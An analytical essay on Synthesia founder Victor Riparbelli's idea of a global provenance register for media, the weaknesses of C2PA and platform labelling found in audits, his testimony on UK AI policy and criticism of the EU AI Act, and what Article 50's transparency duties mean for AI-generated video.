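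1. Someone takes a photo on a phone, edits an image in Photoshop or makes a video in Synthesia, and chooses to register it in a global database.
2. The database stores its origin permanently. He suggests a blockchain, a shared record that is designed so that nobody can alter old entries, though he says he hates the word.
3. When someone uploads the content to YouTube or another platform, the platform recognises it, looks it up and tells viewers who made it, when and with which tools.
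4. Once most content carries this information, anything unverified stands out.

If the Wolf News videos had carried a "made with Synthesia" label, every viewer would have known immediately that the presenters were avatars. Graphika's researchers needed a reverse image search to find that out.

Riparbelli presented C2PA, the provenance standard that Synthesia is working on with Adobe and others, as a way towards this system, but C2PA works differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes C2PA's basic unit as a manifest, a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. When a camera with C2PA takes a picture, it calculates a short code from the file's contents, puts the code in the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. Checking software later recalculates the code, which no longer matches if someone has altered the protected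 part of the picture.

C2PA needs no global database because the manifest is normally attached to the file. This makes it easier to introduce, but a screenshot of the content won't include the manifest. An entry in Riparbelli's database would still apply to the screenshot, provided that the platform could match the copy to the original after cropping or compression. The platform would have to do this for billions of uploads without confusing two people's videos of the same goal.

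Neither system can prove that content is true. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) distinguish provenance, a file's history, from authenticity, which includes whether the file truthfully represents events. They also found serious flaws in C2PA. A photographer had shown that a Nikon camera could sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still showed the signature as valid while another showed it as invalid. The researchers could also replace a file's timestamp, and change the location on a picture from a Google Pixel phone, without the checking software detecting it. The newer specification, from January 2026, includes some of their suggestions, but they still advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

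A blockchain would help with the timestamps, because nobody could secretly backdate an entry. But it would also preserve false entries. If a thief registered somebody else's video first, the blockchain would permanently list the thief as its creator.

### Whether platforms keep and show the data

The third step depends on the platforms, and several tests have checked whether they carry it out. The Washington Post made one video with Sora, confirmed that it contained C2PA data and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in 2025, then repeated the test in 2026 with material from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube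 for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026).

| Test | Material uploaded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed that it was synthetic |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five | From 14% labelled on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
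| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Marked output from ten tools on four platforms | 61% labelled |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different tools and platforms. Indicator's two audits do suggest progress, since every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the AI content the second time. But these were easy cases, because the testers made no effort to hide the content's origin.

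All eight platforms in the Post's test removed the C2PA data. Only YouTube showed a disclosure, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms still commonly stripped such data in 2026. They also collected 10,722 public posts by searching for AI and for subjects such as elections and health, where deception could do wide harm. Experts examined 500 of these posts. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

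Some of the failures look fixable. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta's AI tool marks its images in one format, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA data but missed Google's. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on the C2PA standard, told Indicator that some platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

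The companies have since done more. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026), and X was testing automatic detection in November (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). Instagram, the weakest performer in Indicator's second audit, has instead made creators more responsible for labeling their own work (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026), which helps only when they are honest.

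These tests also measured only whether platforms flag AI content, whereas Riparbelli's fourth step requires them to verify ordinary footage too. YouTube took a small step towards this in October 2024 with a "Captured with a camera" label, described in PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). At that stage, the label required the person filming to follow a careful workflow.

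### People who cannot or will not register

Riparbelli says that creators would choose whether to register, but if unverified content looks suspicious, everyone is under pressure to do so. Some people have good reasons to refuse. Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously. Her editing software uses C2PA because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. The footage might therefore identify her, even though she never used AI. The danger would be greater in Riparbelli's system, because his example label names the creator and a blockchain entry can't easily be deleted.

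Others can't register at all. A witness to a police shooting may have an old phone, and millions of genuine videos are older than any provenance standard. The people who made them would have to convince viewers that the footage is real, after those viewers had learned to treat a missing label as a warning. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at the Open University, told the Washington Post that a world in which people mistrust all footage until someone authenticates it is a "potential dystopia". That world is very close to the future Riparbelli envisions.

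How unfair this would be depends on how many people register their videos. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 videos, of which 100 are deceptive and unregistered. If the makers of the other 900 register 90% of them, 90 honest videos and 100 deceptive ones lack a label, so nearly half of the videos that stand out are honest. If they register only a third, 600 honest videos and 100 deceptive ones lack a label, and viewers can infer very little from a missing label.

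Incomplete labelling can also make viewers too trusting. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading content that had no label. Riparbelli's claim about open-source tools makes this a particular problem for him. If most deceptive videos come from software that adds no provenance data, labels on Synthesia's videos won't expose the deceptive ones, and his system can work only once nearly all honest footage is registered.

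## His positions on UK policy and the EU AI Act

Riparbelli would let creators choose whether to label their work. The EU's AI Act, which he attacked repeatedly in 2024 and 2025, makes some labels compulsory. He first raised his complaints in Westminster, where MPs had invited him to talk about industrial policy.

### Three requests to the UK government

Riparbelli gave evidence to MPs on 16 April 2024, and the transcript appears in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). He had "very low confidence" in governments' ability to pick winning technologies. He thought they should give grants to young companies that can't yet raise money, and give successful ones reasons to stay in the country. For AI companies, he suggested three:

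- Subsidise access to GPUs, the processors that train AI models. He didn't want a state supercomputer, because "no serious company" would use it.
- Anonymise public data on health, climate and transport and offer it to AI companies, perhaps only those based in the UK.
- Require the public sector to use AI as much as it can, which would give British companies a large customer.

The next day, Fortune published his essay on the same theme, *The U.S. and China are leading the world in AI innovation* (2024). He estimated that renting enough computing power to train Meta's Llama 2 models would cost $15 million to $20 million, too much for most startups.

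The first two requests would help AI companies without the state having to choose between them. The third conflicts with his principles. He wants regulators to look at outcomes and ignore the technology, but wants public services to buy a particular technology. A hospital told to use AI might buy a chatbot when another receptionist would have shortened the queue more. If the government set a target for waiting times instead, the hospital could buy AI wherever it worked best.

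### Outcomes, training runs and existential risk

When an MP asked how to regulate AI without needless barriers, Riparbelli proposed listing the harms everyone wants to avoid, such as deepfake impersonation and biased medical decisions, then checking whether existing laws cover them. He opposed rules about algorithms or the size of training runs, which he called arbitrary and thought could be obsolete within six months.

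Much of the EU AI Act is already based on potential harms. It bans some uses of AI and puts stricter duties on others, such as hiring. His objection applies better to its rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The threshold doesn't limit what companies may train, but Riparbelli is right that such a threshold becomes outdated, because more efficient training lets models below it do what once required far more computing.

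The advantage of a threshold is that a regulator can apply it before anyone gets hurt. Courts can deal with voice-cloning fraud after it happens, but if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, acting afterwards would be too late.

Riparbelli gave such dangers little weight, though how little varied. He told the MPs that "sci-fi ideas" about AI were an important part of the discussion and should take up perhaps 10% of it. He praised the UK in Fortune for not "getting lost in pointless debates around existential risks". The praise was odd because the same government had hosted an international AI Safety Summit five months earlier, with catastrophic risks high on the agenda.

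### Complaints about Brussels

At the Commons hearing, Riparbelli said no AI founder would want to be in Europe: "Everyone is fleeing." In August 2024, the month the Act entered into force, he called EU lawmakers "a big group of politicians who don't know what they're talking about" in UKTN's *Why the UK must not make the EU’s AI ‘mistakes’*. He also thought they were obsessed with their own ideologies.

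He was milder before a House of Lords committee that November. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), he wanted regulation to reflect what ethical companies already do, including getting consent and moderating content. He did not take a side on whether AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted work. Simon Barratt, a games developer who testified with him, thought the EU was "probably doing best right now" on that subject.

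Riparbelli made his sharpest attack on EU regulation in July 2025, in Sifted's *Synthesia CEO Victor Riparbelli* (2025). He said he was no Brexiteer, but that in 10 or 15 years Brexit "might turn out to have saved the UK economy" by sparing it "all these stupid regulations". He described meeting an elderly member of the European Parliament who arrived to discuss AI with a stack of papers and no laptop. Riparbelli said he was fine with people wanting to regulate, but couldn't respect the opinion of someone who didn't understand the subject. He didn't say what the man had got wrong about AI, so the story isn't evidence that the law is bad.

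In his remark about Brexit, Riparbelli overlooks that the Act covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. Synthesia is based in London but counts 95% of Germany's DAX 40 companies among its customers, so it has to comply, and Britain no longer has a vote on the rules. Brexit does spare British companies that sell only at home. But to show that this saved the economy, Riparbelli would have to weigh it against the trade Britain lost because of Brexit, and he didn't.

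He gave Parliament other reasons why it is hard to grow a company in Britain. He told it that almost all of Synthesia's venture capital had come from the United States, that experienced executives were scarce, and that he had never met the founder of a billion-dollar British company who had considered listing in London. None of these problems comes from the AI Act. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) similarly accept that bureaucracy holds European startups back but consider AI regulation a separate matter. Tamkivi is a partner in a venture fund, so the argument doesn't come only from campaigners.

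### The letter asking for a pause

Nearly 30 founders and investors signed an open letter in June 2025 asking the EU to pause the AI Act's rollout. Johannes Schildt, a Swedish health-technology founder, drafted it after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze. The signatories asked for a workable plan instead of "a rushed ticking time bomb". Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) named Synthesia's chief operating officer, Steffen Tjerrild, among them. Sifted later reported that Riparbelli had also signed.

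The signatories had a good case on timing, because rules for general-purpose models were due to apply within weeks and the code of practice explaining them was unfinished. Synthesia's Voica warned that without a common baseline, each country would interpret the law differently. That risk is a better reason for finishing the EU's guidance than for dropping its rules.

Another supporter, Julia Elf, feared that investors might avoid European companies because of the extra risk. On uncertainty over copyright, however, Riparbelli had told the Lords that venture capitalists are in the business of taking risks and that customers were the ones who worried.

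The EU answered that there would be "no pause". Civil society groups supported that position in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which defended the Act's safeguards and asked the Commission to focus on enforcing them. The EU nevertheless postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026. The signatories who had asked for a pause got part of what they wanted, but the transparency rules that matter most to Synthesia went ahead.

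Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has proposed his own AI bill, argues that a country doesn't have to choose between innovation and regulation. Riparbelli had unintentionally supported this view when he told the Lords that large companies now prefer suppliers they consider ethical. That preference doesn't mean every rule helps business, so the argument has to be about particular rules.

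By 2026 Riparbelli sounded more hopeful. In *Victor Riparbelli*, an interview published by Google's venture arm, GV, he said EU regulation could feel like "sand in the machine", but "that's changing". He welcomed a plan for a single European company structure and called Europe "a huge opportunity" for Synthesia, which was about to open an office in Paris.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. The table follows the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Most of the duties also have an exception for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

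| Who | Duty | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure they know they are dealing with AI | When it is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates or alters content | Mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial | Standard editing, and changes that don't substantially alter the original |
| Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it | None |
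| Deployer that makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial, at the latest when someone first sees or hears it | Art, satire and fiction need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work |
| Deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that it is artificial | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

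Riparbelli defines deepfakes much more narrowly than the European Commission does. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives three tests for a deepfake: it must closely resemble its subject, the subject must exist or be something that plausibly could, and the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful, which depends partly on what the audience expects. Intent isn't one of the tests, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig stressed in its summary of the draft guidelines that the rules apply even if nobody meant to deceive.

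The article has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and nobody has to label content made before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Synthesia, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $3.4 million, so €15 million is the higher figure. Authorities can take a smaller company's size into account.

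Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in June 2026. Under the code, providers combine digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance some other way and may face more requests for information.

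### A training video under the rules

Suppose a German manufacturer uses Synthesia to make a fire-safety video. An employee types the script, picks a ready-made avatar and posts the result on the company's intranet.

Synthesia is the provider, so it must mark the video in a form that software can read. The Commission allows a narrow exemption from marking for some business-to-business uses, but Synthesia's policy is to add C2PA provenance data to "relevant" videos by default. The manufacturer is the deployer, so it must decide whether viewers need a visible label. The employee who typed the script has no separate obligation because she was acting for the company.

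The video needs that label if it is a deepfake. It probably passes the first two tests, since the avatar looks like a real person and is modelled on one. The third is less certain. New recruits might take the presenter for someone a camera filmed, but workers who know that all their training videos use avatars may not. Most viewers in Riparbelli's focus groups didn't notice that the video was synthetic, which suggests that a label is needed. As Synthesia makes its avatars more convincing, its customers will need to disclose them more often.

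The limited audience helps the manufacturer a little. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that deployers must consider viewers who are easier to mislead, if they are likely to be watching. But a company that publishes something only in a corporate newsletter doesn't have to assume the public will see it.

In its guidance for customers, Synthesia warns that a realistic presenter can fall under the disclosure rule even if it doesn't depict an identifiable person, and suggests assuming in doubtful cases that a label is probably needed. An avatar of the manufacturer's chief executive would be a clearer case. According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission's guidelines treat a synthetic chief executive addressing employees as a deepfake, even if the executive agreed to it and every word is true.

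A cartoon firefighter reading the same script would still need Synthesia's machine-readable mark, but the manufacturer could leave off the label because no reasonable viewer would mistake the cartoon for real footage. Synthesia's newer interactive avatars can play a customer while a salesperson practises. Synthesia also has to make sure the salesperson knows the customer is artificial, unless that is obvious.

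### What Riparbelli and Synthesia say about Article 50

None of the attacks quoted above mentions Article 50, and Riparbelli's clearest statement about it is favourable. At a G7 lunch in June 2026, he boasted that Synthesia was the first European company to sign the code, after months of work with the EU's AI Office "to make the document workable" (Synthesia's *Victor Riparbelli attends G7 AI lunch in Évian* (2026)).

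Synthesia had taken part in all three rounds of drafting. In the company's *Supporting the European Code of Practice on AI-generated content* (2026), Voica welcomed changes that made the code easier on startups and took into account that business videos circulate differently from social media posts. Riparbelli can dislike the Act and still help make one article practical without contradicting himself. But Synthesia got "more pragmatic rules" by talking to officials, which is some evidence that they were willing to learn and is hard to reconcile with his view of Brussels.

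Article 50 also does part of what he wants. His proposed register would tell viewers where content came from, and the article requires a machine-readable record of whether AI made it. His scheme is voluntary and also covers camera footage, whereas the EU's is compulsory and covers only AI. That narrower scope makes it the kind of technology-based rule he opposed in 2023.

The EU has limited the problem Riparbelli raised with his old example of removing a bystander from a family photo. Someone who edits a photo for private use does not have to label it. The maker of the editing tool must mark the result only if the change goes beyond standard editing, and for the family that means only an invisible mark in the file. Riparbelli correctly predicted that it would be hard to decide which edits should count, and the Commission has had to give examples of what goes beyond standard editing.

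When Synthesia announced in July that it had signed the code, it had not yet put all of the code's marking in place. Viewers could check a video's provenance data in Synthesia's online player, but downloaded files wouldn't include the data until the company added signed downloads, which it planned to do later in the year (Synthesia, 2026). It was also only "exploring" invisible watermarks, the code's other layer of marking.

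### Where the rules may be too weak

Henry Ajder's complaint about laws that bind only the well-behaved applies to much of Article 50. The fire-safety video probably needs a label, but a private individual who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media doesn't have to add one, because the Act excludes purely personal use. That person may still face punishment under other laws, and labelling an illegal image doesn't make it legal.

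Platforms are a larger gap. A service that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer, so the Commission "strongly" encourages it to preserve marks and labels but can't use Article 50 to make it do so. Even if Synthesia marks a video correctly, a platform can strip the data without breaching Article 50. Several platforms were stripping marking data in tests by the Washington Post and by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Voica wrote that responsibility has to be shared along the whole chain, including platforms, because no single company controls all of it.

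The EU AI Act partly covers open-source software. Anyone who releases a complete open-source video generator has to make it mark its output, but someone who releases only a component, such as a model for others to build into their own tools, does not. If Riparbelli is right that most misuse comes from open-source tools, stricter duties on Synthesia would achieve little, and the EU would achieve more by closing this gap. Even then, a user who can change the code may be able to remove the marking.

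Enforcement is also unsettled. It falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, but the law firm Reed Smith finds that consumer and data protection regulators currently do most of the scrutiny of synthetic content. The firm expects the authorities will need a clearer division of responsibilities.

### UK policy in December 2026

Britain still has no general AI law like the EU's. It has relied on existing regulators and on narrower measures such as the offences covering fake intimate images. This is close to the approach Riparbelli praised in 2024. Synthesia has agreed with the government to help train 10 million workers in AI over four years.

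However, the government's concerns have moved away from Riparbelli's. At the G7 in June, he said that people spend "too much energy thinking about the worst case or fearing the unknown". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

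A parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated AI bill in September. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British companies may therefore wait some time to learn what a domestic law would require. Meanwhile, those selling AI video in the EU must follow Article 50.
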